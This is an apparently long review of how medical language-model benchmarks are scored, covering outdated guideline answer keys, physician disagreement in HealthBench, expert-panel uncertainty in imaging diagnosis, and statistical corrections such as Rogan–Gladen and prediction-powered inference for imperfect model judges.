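The models' accuracy also declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the date when their training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that a new guideline has few mentions on the web at first and gains more over the years. If so, a model may give outdated advice even about revisions published well before its training data ended. Search tools did not reliably help, since one raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance by 5.6 points and another lowered it by 3.2. In one failed case, the tool retrieved the right guideline along with other documents that may have contradicted it.

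### When the model has the new evidence in front of it

A model can also fail to apply an update it has just been given. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* tests this with ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 revisions from 308 pairs of guideline editions. The guideline histories come from Guan and colleagues' collection, so the two studies are not fully independent. In the main test, a model receives the old recommendation and supporting evidence from the new edition, and has to write the updated recommendation. GPT-5 then grades the answer on whether it reflects the direction of the change, whether it is clinically consistent with the new recommendation, and whether it includes every clinically important part of the revision.

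The strongest of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the revisions, gave a clinically correct answer to 91.6% and fully incorporated 77.9%. The lowest rate of full incorporation among the models was 50.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score can therefore range from 78% to 98% for the same answers and the same reference, depending on how strictly the grader applies the reference.

Most incomplete answers did not contain outdated advice. Qwen3-4B, the small model the paper examines most closely, did not fully incorporate 41.5% of the revisions but kept superseded content on only 5.9%. Common errors included omitting a detail or condition and changing the strength of the recommendation. A grader who counted every incomplete answer as outdated would greatly overstate how often the model gives outdated advice. Superseded content was most common, at 10.7%, when only the strength of a recommendation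 had changed. The rate was 3.0% when the recommendation was entirely new, because there was usually less old advice to repeat.

Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers with superseded content from 5.9% to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation hardly changed, at 59.3% compared with 58.5%. Apparently, the model's failures were not only because it relied too heavily on the old recommendation.

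Two physicians graded 300 of the answers and judged that 52.0% fully incorporated the revision, compared with 57.3% when GPT-5 graded them. Of the 144 answers the physicians judged incomplete, 61 were clinically incorrect, and the others left something out without being wrong. GPT-5 extracted and verified the revisions as well as grading the answers, and its developer, OpenAI, also made the three highest-scoring models, so their lead over the others may be somewhat too large.

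### Advice without a source

A model may follow a real guideline that differs from the one in the answer key. An evaluator could recognize this if the model named its source, but models rarely name it correctly. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents CPGBench, which covers 32,155 recommendations from nine countries and regions and two international bodies. A language model wrote a conversation around each recommendation. Eight models then had to identify the recommendation in the conversation and name the guideline it came from. In a separate task, they had to give advice that followed the recommendation.

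The models identified between 71.1% and 89.6% of the recommendations but named the right guideline for only 3.6% to 29.7%. Their advice followed the recommendation in 21.8% to 63.2% of the conversations. Detection rates also varied with the country or organization that issued the recommendations, with a standard deviation of about 3 points for DeepSeek-R1 and nearly 8 for Qwen3-4B.

The low adherence rates don't show how much of the advice was bad. Tan and colleagues included guidelines from as far back as 2015, so some of the recommendations are probably out of date. A model could therefore lose points for giving newer advice or another country's. Clinicians from 24 specialties confirmed that the benchmark reproduces its source guidelines almost perfectly, but this doesn't show that the recommendations are current.

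Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and mitigating medical knowledge drift and conflicts in large language models*, put conflicting information into the prompt and tested whether a model endorsed the current recommendation and rejected an outdated one. As Guan and colleagues point out, the team made up the outdated versions instead of taking them from older editions. The test can therefore show how models handle a conflict, but not how much real revisions would change their scores.

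### Outdated model or outdated key?

When a model and an answer key disagree about a guideline that has changed, either may be out of date, and a score alone can't show which. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, report a rare case in which both the model and the key vary. They trained Qwen3-4B on current recommendations from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American alliance of cancer centers, and tested it on two benchmarks before and after training. Their own benchmark, SEER-Bench, follows current standards and asks for the stage of real tumors from an American cancer registry. The other, MedGUIDE, is an older multiple-choice benchmark built from NCCN guidelines.

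When experts compared parts of MedGUIDE with the latest guidelines, 92.2% of the liver cancer questions still matched, but only 43.8% of the questions on the most common type of lung cancer did. NCCN updates its lung cancer guideline four to six times a year and its liver cancer guideline one to three times.

| | Liver cancer: current key | Liver cancer: older key, 92% still valid | Lung cancer: current key | Lung cancer: older key, 44% still valid |
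|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.9% | 63.1% | 44.8% | 32.7% |
| After training | 80.8% | 82.1% | 58.4% | 23.2% |

The training improved the model's scores on both liver cancer tests and the current lung cancer test, but its score on the outdated lung cancer answer key fell by 9.5 points. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with three other ways of presenting the same training material. A developer who had only the older lung cancer questions would have concluded that the training did harm. The comparison is imperfect because one benchmark asks mainly about tumor stage and the other mainly about how to manage the disease. But the liver cancer results make it unlikely that the training simply made the model worse at MedGUIDE's type of question.

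High scores on the older lung cancer questions are suspicious too. A model that always gave the current recommendation should match the key on about 44% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1%, so it must have matched the key on at least 73% of the questions whose keyed answers no longer agree with the guideline. It may have learned the old guideline or the benchmark itself. The current recommendation may also have been missing from the options, in which case the question had no correct answer and matching the key would not mean the model was out of date.

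An evaluator who suspects that the answer key is outdated can give the model the current guideline along with each question. The BMJ experiment did this with a revised article, which raised scores against a revised key by 15 points. If the current guideline lowers the model's score instead, the evaluator should check the key before attributing the drop to the model, starting with the questions on which the model's answer changed.

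## Studies of disagreement among experts

Many health questions have no guideline that settles them, so benchmark builders ask physicians what a good answer should contain. The physicians' judgments then become the reference standard, but physicians often disagree. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, includes unusually detailed data on how often they do.

### How HealthBench grades an answer

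HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations between a model and a patient or clinician. According to Warner and colleagues, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote rubrics for these conversations, with 48,562 distinct criteria. Most rubrics are specific to one conversation. A separate set of 34 *consensus criteria*, which several physicians validated, covers important behavior that recurs across conversations, such as sending a patient to the emergency room.

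Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid. A model judge, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's version, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. A conversation's score is the total points earned divided by the most points available. Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever, and the rubric gives 8 points for asking the child's age, 5 for explaining when to go to the hospital, and −6 for recommending aspirin. An answer that asks the age but recommends aspirin scores (8 − 6) / 13, or about 15%. Every conversation counts equally in the final average, however many criteria it has (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026).

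The yes-or-no format should help graders agree, because Google Research found that raters agreed more when answering precise yes-or-no questions than when using a rating scale.

### How often physicians disagree

To check the judge, OpenAI also had physicians grade answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. A case is one answer paired with one consensus criterion, and 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They judged that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time. Two physicians answering "yes" at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so the actual rate was only about a third lower than chance.

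Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the yes-or-no labels into three parts:

- *The physician (2.4%).* Some physicians are consistently stricter than others, but this hardly matters. Removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.
- *The criterion (15.8%).* Some criteria are easier to meet than others.
- *Everything else (81.8%).* This includes the quality of the particular answer, how a particular physician reacted to it, and chance.

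Of the 81.8%, about 60 percentage points reflect disagreement between physicians, and roughly 20 reflect differences between good and bad answers that both physicians recognized as such. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within pairs of graders is half the rate at which they disagree. Here that is about 0.11, or about 60% of the total variance of 0.18.

The choice of criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement among physicians, and no two medical specialties differed significantly. The clearest pattern came from labels that a separate group of physicians had attached to some of the conversations. This group labeled uncertainty as *reducible* when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, and as *irreducible* when the medical question itself had no clear answer.

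| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of disagreement are the number of disagreements divided by the number of agreements. For conversations with reducible uncertainty, the odds are 28 to 72, or 0.39, which is 2.55 times the 0.15 for conversations without uncertainty. Missing context probably accounts for only part of this increase. Conversations separately labeled as having insufficient context had 1.56 times the odds of disagreement of those without that label, with a disagreement rate of 35.3% compared with 25.8%.

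Surprisingly, medical ambiguity made no difference. One possible reason is that the physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion, and some criteria are about expressing uncertainty appropriately. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer admitted the uncertainty. The result therefore doesn't show that physicians agree on unsettled medical questions. The uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so adding the missing context probably wouldn't resolve most disagreements.

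Physicians may also disagree with their own earlier judgments. The HealthBench data can't show how often this happens, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

These figures all concern the 34 consensus criteria. Physicians might also disagree about whether each of the thousands of criteria written for single conversations belongs in its rubric at all. A Chinese benchmark, *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this disagreement is large. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of its cases, and a separate group of physicians graded them against rubrics of 30 criteria per case. The answers met an average of only 10 criteria, or 34%. Eleven AI models met between 40% and 52%, but an AI model graded their answers,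 so the figures are not directly comparable.

The 34% is weak evidence of bad advice, because a rubric with 30 entries includes many items that a physician might reasonably leave out, and the team had excluded cases on which AI models did well. But it means that a model that scores 50% on such a rubric may be giving fuller answers than a physician would.

### A judge that agrees with physicians but misses errors

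OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. *Position* examines what this means for the 5,105 cases in which the graders judged whether an answer was factually accurate.

| | GPT-4.1: accurate | GPT-4.1: inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Both physicians: accurate** | 3,175 | 221 |
| **Physicians disagreed** | 1,050 | 208 |
| **Both physicians: inaccurate** | 246 | 205 |

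From these counts, GPT-4.1 matched an individual physician's label 78.5% of the time, while two physicians matched each other 75.4% of the time. But a judge that called every answer accurate would have matched 78.8% of the labels. When both physicians found an answer inaccurate, GPT-4.1 called it accurate in 246 of 451 cases (55%). A judge can therefore have a high rate of agreement with physicians and still miss most of the errors they find. OpenAI's measure is an F1 score averaged over the two verdicts, which would be low for a judge that always said "accurate".

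*Position* also calculates how accurate GPT-4.1 could be, given these labels. If it was wrong whenever at least one physician disagreed with it, its accuracy was 66.2%. If it was right every time, its accuracy was 100%, and the physicians' was 78.5%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the labels alone can't rule out either.

### The highest score an expert can expect

Disagreement also limits how well an expert can score against a panel. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, describe this with a biased coin. Let *p* be the probability that an expert chooses the label that most experts choose. If the majority label serves as the correct answer, then

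expected accuracy = *p*.

Suppose 60% of radiologists would call the heart enlarged on each of 100 X-rays. Another radiologist with the same training can expect to match the majority on 60 of them, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. The chance of matching on 80 or more is less than 1 in 50,000. Someone who tosses a coin can expect to match on 50, ten fewer than the radiologist. If 90% of radiologists would call the heart enlarged, the radiologist would match on at least 80 in about 99% of such tests, and would usually match on about 40 more X-rays than the person tossing a coin.

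Elangovan and colleagues compared this prediction with real readings of 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had supplied the reference labels, and three others had read the same images. On the question of whether the heart was enlarged, the panel had split 3–2 on 142 X-rays and 4–1 on 196, and had agreed on the remaining 162. Using 0.97 as the value of *p* for the unanimous X-rays, the expected accuracy is

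(142 × 0.60 + 196 × 0.80 + 162 × 0.97) / 500 = 0.80.

The three radiologists averaged 0.81. Across nine kinds of finding, their average accuracy was 0.95 where the panel was unanimous and 0.63 where it split 3–2.

Their lead over AI models also shrank on the disputed X-rays, most clearly for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Panel's votes | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
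|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |

The models had slightly higher F1 scores than the radiologists on the 3–2 X-rays. Newer models may do better on the unanimous ones, but the same problem would affect any comparison that relied mainly on disputed images. The problem also affects comparisons between models. Gemini 2.5 appeared better than its successor, Gemini 3, on the 3–2 X-rays, but Gemini 3 did better on the unanimous ones.

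When even experts score low, Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This can leave very few cases in a group. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists and Gemini 3 had similar F1 scores overall (0.68 and 0.66), but on the X-rays with unanimous agreement, the radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini 3 scored 0.35. The panel found an enlarged heart in only about six of those 162 X-rays, so a few different readings could change that comparison considerably.

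### When the outvoted expert is right

The coin model defines the correct answer as the majority's answer, so anyone who is right when the majority is wrong is marked wrong. Suppose a later, more reliable scan shows that the majority was right on only 70 of 100 disputed X-rays. A radiologist who read all 100 correctly would score 70%, while one who copied the majority would score 100%. A low score on disputed cases may mean that the cases are hard, that the radiologist is poor, or that the radiologist is better than the majority.

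Relying on the unanimous cases avoids some of this trouble, but those are the cases on which physicians need the least help. Experts can also be unanimous and wrong. *Position* objects that a benchmark based on agreement can't recognize a model that has learned something physicians don't yet know.

An independent test can sometimes settle which experts were right, but the test itself may depend on human judgment. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases in three Spanish hospitals. Examining the tissue is normally the decisive test for this skin cancer, but the specialists who did so had an average Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

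In other cases, the image may not contain enough information for anyone to find the right answer. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five types of neural network to diagnose skin growths from magnified photographs. All five misclassified the same images more often than chance would explain. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then examined 190 of these images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Cohen's kappa for their agreement with the dataset's labels was 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the difficult ones. They also agreed less with each other on the difficult images.

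Eighteen of the 270 images were hard to diagnose because they were blurred or otherwise of poor quality. Some of the labels on the difficult images may also be wrong, since the dermatologists rarely agreed with them. In either case, a model that fails on these images may be no worse than an expert given the same ones.

### Keeping several plausible diagnoses

An evaluator can keep all the diagnoses that experts considered plausible instead of choosing one label. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, using photographs of skin conditions with 419 possible diagnoses. In one case, six dermatologists ranked the likely diagnoses. Two put hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, first. One chose melanoma, and another considered hemangioma, melanoma and a skin tag equally likely. The other two each put a different condition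 first.

The usual method gives a diagnosis 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third. If tied diagnoses each receive full points, hemangioma gets 3.5 and melanoma 3.3. A standard evaluation then records hemangioma as the correct answer and discards melanoma, although their scores are almost equal.

Stutz and colleagues convert the rankings into probabilities for all the diagnoses. Because six opinions are a small sample, they use a statistical model to generate 1,000 slightly different sets of probabilities compatible with the rankings. In each set, they find the most probable diagnosis and check whether the AI model included it among its three suggestions. The *uncertainty-adjusted accuracy* is the share of these checks that the AI model passes, averaged over all cases.

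In the example, model A suggested hemangioma and two kinds of mole, while model B suggested hemangioma, melanoma and one kind of mole. Both would be correct if hemangioma were the only accepted answer. With the adjusted score, model B gets 1.00 and model A gets 0.70, because melanoma came first in 30% of the sets. Model A therefore loses credit for leaving out a dangerous cancer that several dermatologists had considered.

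In the full dataset, the most likely diagnosis was considerably uncertain for at least a quarter of the cases. Scores against a single label were usually too high. For one AI model, accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points depending on which of the 1,000 sets served as the reference. When Stutz and colleagues required the model's top two or three diagnoses to match the dermatologists', accuracy fell much further, and the ranking of the four models changed.

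Two dermatologists reviewed some of the most disputed cases. They usually attributed the disagreement to unclear images or missing information, and rarely to a colleague's mistake. This is consistent with the HealthBench result for missing context.

A companion paper, *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), found a similar problem in systems that give a list of possible diagnoses. It adjusted the length of the lists so that they would contain the correct diagnosis 72% of the time, using voted labels as the reference. When measured against the experts' full annotations, the lists fell short of that target by 10% on average.

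The adjusted scores depend on a *reliability* parameter, which represents how much the evaluator trusts the dermatologists. Higher reliability keeps the 1,000 sets closer to the original rankings, and infinite reliability gives the ordinary single-label score. The data don't determine the right value, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of values. The scores also depend on the statistical model, and using a different one lowers model A's score in the example from 0.70 to 0.52. Neither statistical model can correct a mistake that all the dermatologists share, and latent class models can't either.

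### Basing rubrics on guidelines instead

In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that HealthBench should not depend on physicians' opinions, which can build regional biases and personal habits into a rubric. They consider this especially harmful in low- and middle-income countries, where the rubrics often don't fit local guidelines and cover some tropical diseases poorly. They propose linking each criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline and giving more weight to criteria with stronger evidence, as rated by GRADE.

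The HealthBench data only partly test this criticism. Some physicians were consistently stricter than others, but the differences were small, so individual strictness matters little. However, a regional bias shared by both graders would not appear as disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas did not compare physicians from different countries.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links each medical claim in its rubric to a source passage and records the document's version, the region and the type of patient it covers. The sources come from about 40,000 documents ranked in three tiers: current guidelines and official safety documents, then professional consensus statements, then textbooks and hospital procedures. When a guideline changes, the benchmark's maintainers can find the affected criteria without rereading the whole benchmark. However,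 the ranking is the team's own, and it doesn't settle a conflict between two current guidelines.

Official bodies often contradict each other, so someone has to choose which guideline to follow. Guidelines also leave many questions open, especially for patients with several conditions. *Position* describes an 87-year-old woman with heart disease who was taking diltiazem, a heart drug that can cause swelling. Her doctors were treating the swelling with furosemide, which removes fluid but had worsened her low potassium. Her physician recognized the chain of side effects, stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians, recommended more furosemide and described its plan as guideline-directed. A rubric based only on the heart failure guidelines might well have given that plan a high score.

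Physicians may also follow guidelines closely when they write rubrics. *Position* examined HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark with 1,135 criteria for questions from medical professionals. About 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions had direct support in a guideline or similar document. Large studies find that only about 55% to 60% of actual care follows guidelines. Some of that gap reflects outdated knowledge, but some may reflect good reasons to treat a particular patient differently, which physicians leave out when they write general criteria.

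Linking these criteria to their sources would make them easier to check and update, but for most of them it would probably not change what counts as a good answer. The remaining 14% would still need physicians' judgment, as would exceptions like the woman on diltiazem. Mutisya and colleagues would let context override a guideline, but a benchmark would then need physicians to decide when it should.

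## Correcting a score when the reference's error rate can be measured

An evaluator who knows how often a reference or judge makes each kind of mistake can use algebra to remove the average effect of those mistakes from a score. Epidemiologists developed such corrections for screening tests, and since late 2025 researchers have been applying them to model judges.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Suppose a model judge marks each answer as correct or incorrect. Its sensitivity (Se) is then the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If the tested model's true accuracy is *a*, the share of answers that the judge accepts is

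observed score = *a* × Se + (1 − *a*)(1 − Sp).

The second term is the incorrect answers that get through. Solving for *a* gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

corrected score = (observed score + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the share of people who test positive.

If a judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80% accepts 85% of a model's answers, the corrected score is (0.85 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.65 / 0.75, or 86.7%. At that score, about 867 of 1,000 answers would be correct. The judge would accept about 823 of those and about 27 of the 133 incorrect ones, for a total of 850, which matches the 85% acceptance rate.

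If the same judge accepts 97% of the answers, the formula gives 0.77 / 0.75, or 102.7%, which is impossible. A judge that accepts only 95% of correct answers should accept about 95% of a flawless model's answers, and fewer if the model makes mistakes. So either chance raised the acceptance rate in this sample, or the judge's sensitivity on these answers is higher than the evaluator thought. Capping the result at 100% would hide this discrepancy.

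### Small denominators

The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often. The formula divides any error in the observed score by *J*. For the judge above, *J* is 0.75, so a one-point error becomes 1.3 points. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, *J* is 0.2 and the same error becomes five points.

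The judge's error rates are uncertain too, because the evaluator has to estimate them from a calibration set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected score:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *a*² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / *J*²,

where *p* is the observed score, *n* is the number of answers that the judge graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration set. Suppose the judge in the example graded 1,000 answers and physicians labeled a random 200 others. About 173 of the 200 would be correct and 27 incorrect, and the corrected score would be 86.7%, plus or minus 5.5 points. But the physicians' 200 labels are already an estimate of the model's accuracy, with a margin of only 4.7 points. In this case the evaluator would do better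 to ignore the judge.

Most problems with small calibration sets come from having too few examples of the rarer kind of answer. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, used a model judge to check whether the films and products that language models recommended existed in a catalog. A person labeled 201 of the recommendations, but only three of the labeled films were missing from the catalog, so the estimate of the judge's specificity for films depended on three labels. When Ravikumar applied the Rogan–Gladen formula, three of the four corrected rates for films fell below zero.

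### Correcting sensitivity and specificity

The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects a single rate. Gart and Buck, Staquet and colleagues, and later Hermann Brenner in 1996 gave formulas for a related problem, finding a test's true sensitivity and specificity when the reference has known error rates. The earlier example of 20,000 patient messages illustrates these formulas. The model's true sensitivity and specificity were both 95%, and the panel's were 90% and 95%.

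| | Panel: urgent | Panel: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: urgent** | 1,755 | 1,045 | 2,800 |
| **Model: not urgent** | 945 | 16,255 | 17,200 |
| **Total** | 2,700 | 17,300 | 20,000 |

The model's apparent sensitivity was 65%. With SpR again standing for the panel's specificity, the correction by Staquet and colleagues is

corrected sensitivity = (model's positives × SpR − model's positives that the panel rejects) / (panel's positives − all cases × (1 − SpR)).

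In this example, the corrected sensitivity is (2,800 × 0.95 − 1,045) / (2,700 − 20,000 × 0.05) = 1,615 / 1,700 = 95%. The numerator equals the 1,900 urgent messages that the model flags times the panel's *J* of 0.85, and the denominator equals all 2,000 urgent messages times the same *J*, so *J* cancels out. A matching formula recovers the specificity. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues show that Gart and Buck's correction, though written differently, is algebraically equivalent.

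The result depends heavily on the panel's assumed specificity. The corrected sensitivity would be 80% if the evaluator assumed a specificity of 97% instead of 95%, and 120% if the evaluator assumed 93%. Urgent messages are rare, so a small change in specificity greatly changes how many of the panel's positives are false alarms.

Brenner's correction makes the estimate worse. In the example, it lowers the estimated sensitivity from 65% to 50%, when the true value is 95%. The formula, as Umemneku Chikere and colleagues give it, is the earlier formula for apparent sensitivity with observed values in place of the true ones, so it applies the distortion a second time instead of reversing it.

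Researchers tested the Staquet and Brenner corrections in a simulation with a prevalence of 30%, drawing 200 random samples at each of several sizes, from 50 to 1,000 patients. The reference was better than the test, worse, or equally good. When errors were independent, the Staquet correction came close to the true values in all three cases, although the researchers recommend more than 200 patients when the test is better than the reference. The uncorrected sensitivity was always more than 10 points too low. Brenner's correction performed worse overall than no correction.

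When the prevalence was varied from 0 to 100%, the Staquet correction could produce impossible values at prevalences below 10% and above 90%, because its denominator approaches zero. At a prevalence of 1%, the average corrected sensitivity across the samples was about 5 trillion.

Both corrections failed when the test and the reference shared errors. In one scenario, sensitivity and specificity were both 80% for the test and both 90% for the reference, and the errors of the two had a covariance of 0.05 (a correlation of about 0.42). At a prevalence of 30%, the Staquet formula gives the test a sensitivity of 101%, while the uncorrected figure is 82%, close to the true 80%. The shared errors made the test look better, the reference's other errors made it look worse, and the correction removed only the second effect.

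The choice of formula can greatly change the corrected score. In a study that screened HIV patients for precancerous anal lesions, the cell test had a sensitivity of 65% against biopsy, 89% after the Staquet correction and 50% after Brenner's. The corrections used biopsy error rates from an earlier study of different patients. In a dental study where the reference found early decay in 92% of teeth, the Staquet method estimated the true prevalence at 120%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that an impossible value can indicate dependent errors, but can also arise when the errors are independent.

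### Correcting model judges

Lee and colleagues applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to evaluating language models in a paper that first appeared in November 2025. They point out that a judge's raw score is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. For a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the raw score is right only for a model that is 75% accurate.

In their simulations with this judge, each run had 1,000 graded answers and 200 calibration labels. The 95% confidence intervals around the corrected score contained the true accuracy in about 95% of runs, as they should. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few levels of accuracy.

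Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and 10% of the human votes were used for calibration. Averaged over 100 random splits, the correction brought the error in six models' estimated win rates close to zero. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so many real differences between models would be too small to detect.

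Calibrating a judge is a better use of human labels than grading answers directly only if the judge is accurate enough. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can grade unlimited answers for free, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that both must be at least 85% when the model being evaluated is right half the time, which is the least demanding case, and about 93% when the model is right 90% of the time. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the requirement, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

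Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would have needed fewer human labels to calibrate the judge than to check a random sample of answers directly. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, no pairing would have. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether calibrating it would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 gets about 81% of MMLU-Pro right, so a judge that accepts nearly all its answers looks accurate, as on HealthBench.

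### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen method uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates and discards what they show about the model's accuracy. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses them more directly. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the calibration set, and shifts the large set's score by that amount:

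estimate = judge's score on the large set + (human score − judge's score, both on the calibration set).

Suppose the judge accepts 85% of 1,000 answers. On 200 other answers from the same model, the judge accepts 170 and physicians accept 174. The judge's score on those 200 is two points too low, so the corrected estimate for the model is 87%. This method doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

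A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human score on the calibration set + λ × (judge's score on the large set − judge's score on the calibration set).

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, and that a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone.

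Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, if the calibration set is a random sample. With 1,000 graded answers and 200 human labels, their variance formulas give the following margins for the earlier judge.

| Method | 95% margin |
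|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.5 points |
| Human labels alone | ±4.7 points |
| PPI | ±4.3 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight (about 0.57) | ±3.6 points |

The difference is much larger for weak judges. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge with 60% sensitivity and specificity, and the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. They also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes, or 41 to 49 per comparison, as the calibration set. On a scale from 0 to 100, the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, and the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide.

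Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, offer another way to use a small calibration set. They estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This adds a small bias but reduces random error. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods that treat all answers alike. When they also estimated separate error rates for answers on which the judge was more or less confident, it was up to about 30% lower than with the strongest alternative.

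PPI, unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, requires the model to be right about as often on the calibration set as on the large set, because the judge's average error depends on the mix of correct and incorrect answers. When Lee and colleagues simulated calibration sets on which the model did better or worse than on the test, PPI became biased, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate did not. An evaluator who deliberately collects difficult cases for calibration therefore can't simply put them into the PPI formula.

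### Reusing one calibration for several models

The Rogan–Gladen formula requires the judge to make each kind of mistake at the same rate on the calibration set and the set being scored. If those rates also hold across models, one calibration set can serve them all, which saves a lot of labeling. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing a calibration set across models can make the corrected scores badly wrong.

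Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. After a Rogan–Gladen correction with shared calibration, Gemma appeared 33 points worse, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

The reason is simple. When two models share the same Se and Sp, subtracting one corrected score from the other leaves

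corrected gap = observed gap / *J*.

As long as *J* is positive, using the same calibration for both models can enlarge the gap between their scores but can't reverse it. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the Rogan–Gladen interval for the gap then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true figure.

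Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a warning that a shared calibration may bias the comparison, but a small difference does not rule this out. In mathematics, for example, the two models were practically tied and the data did not rule out an equal *J*, yet the shared calibration put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

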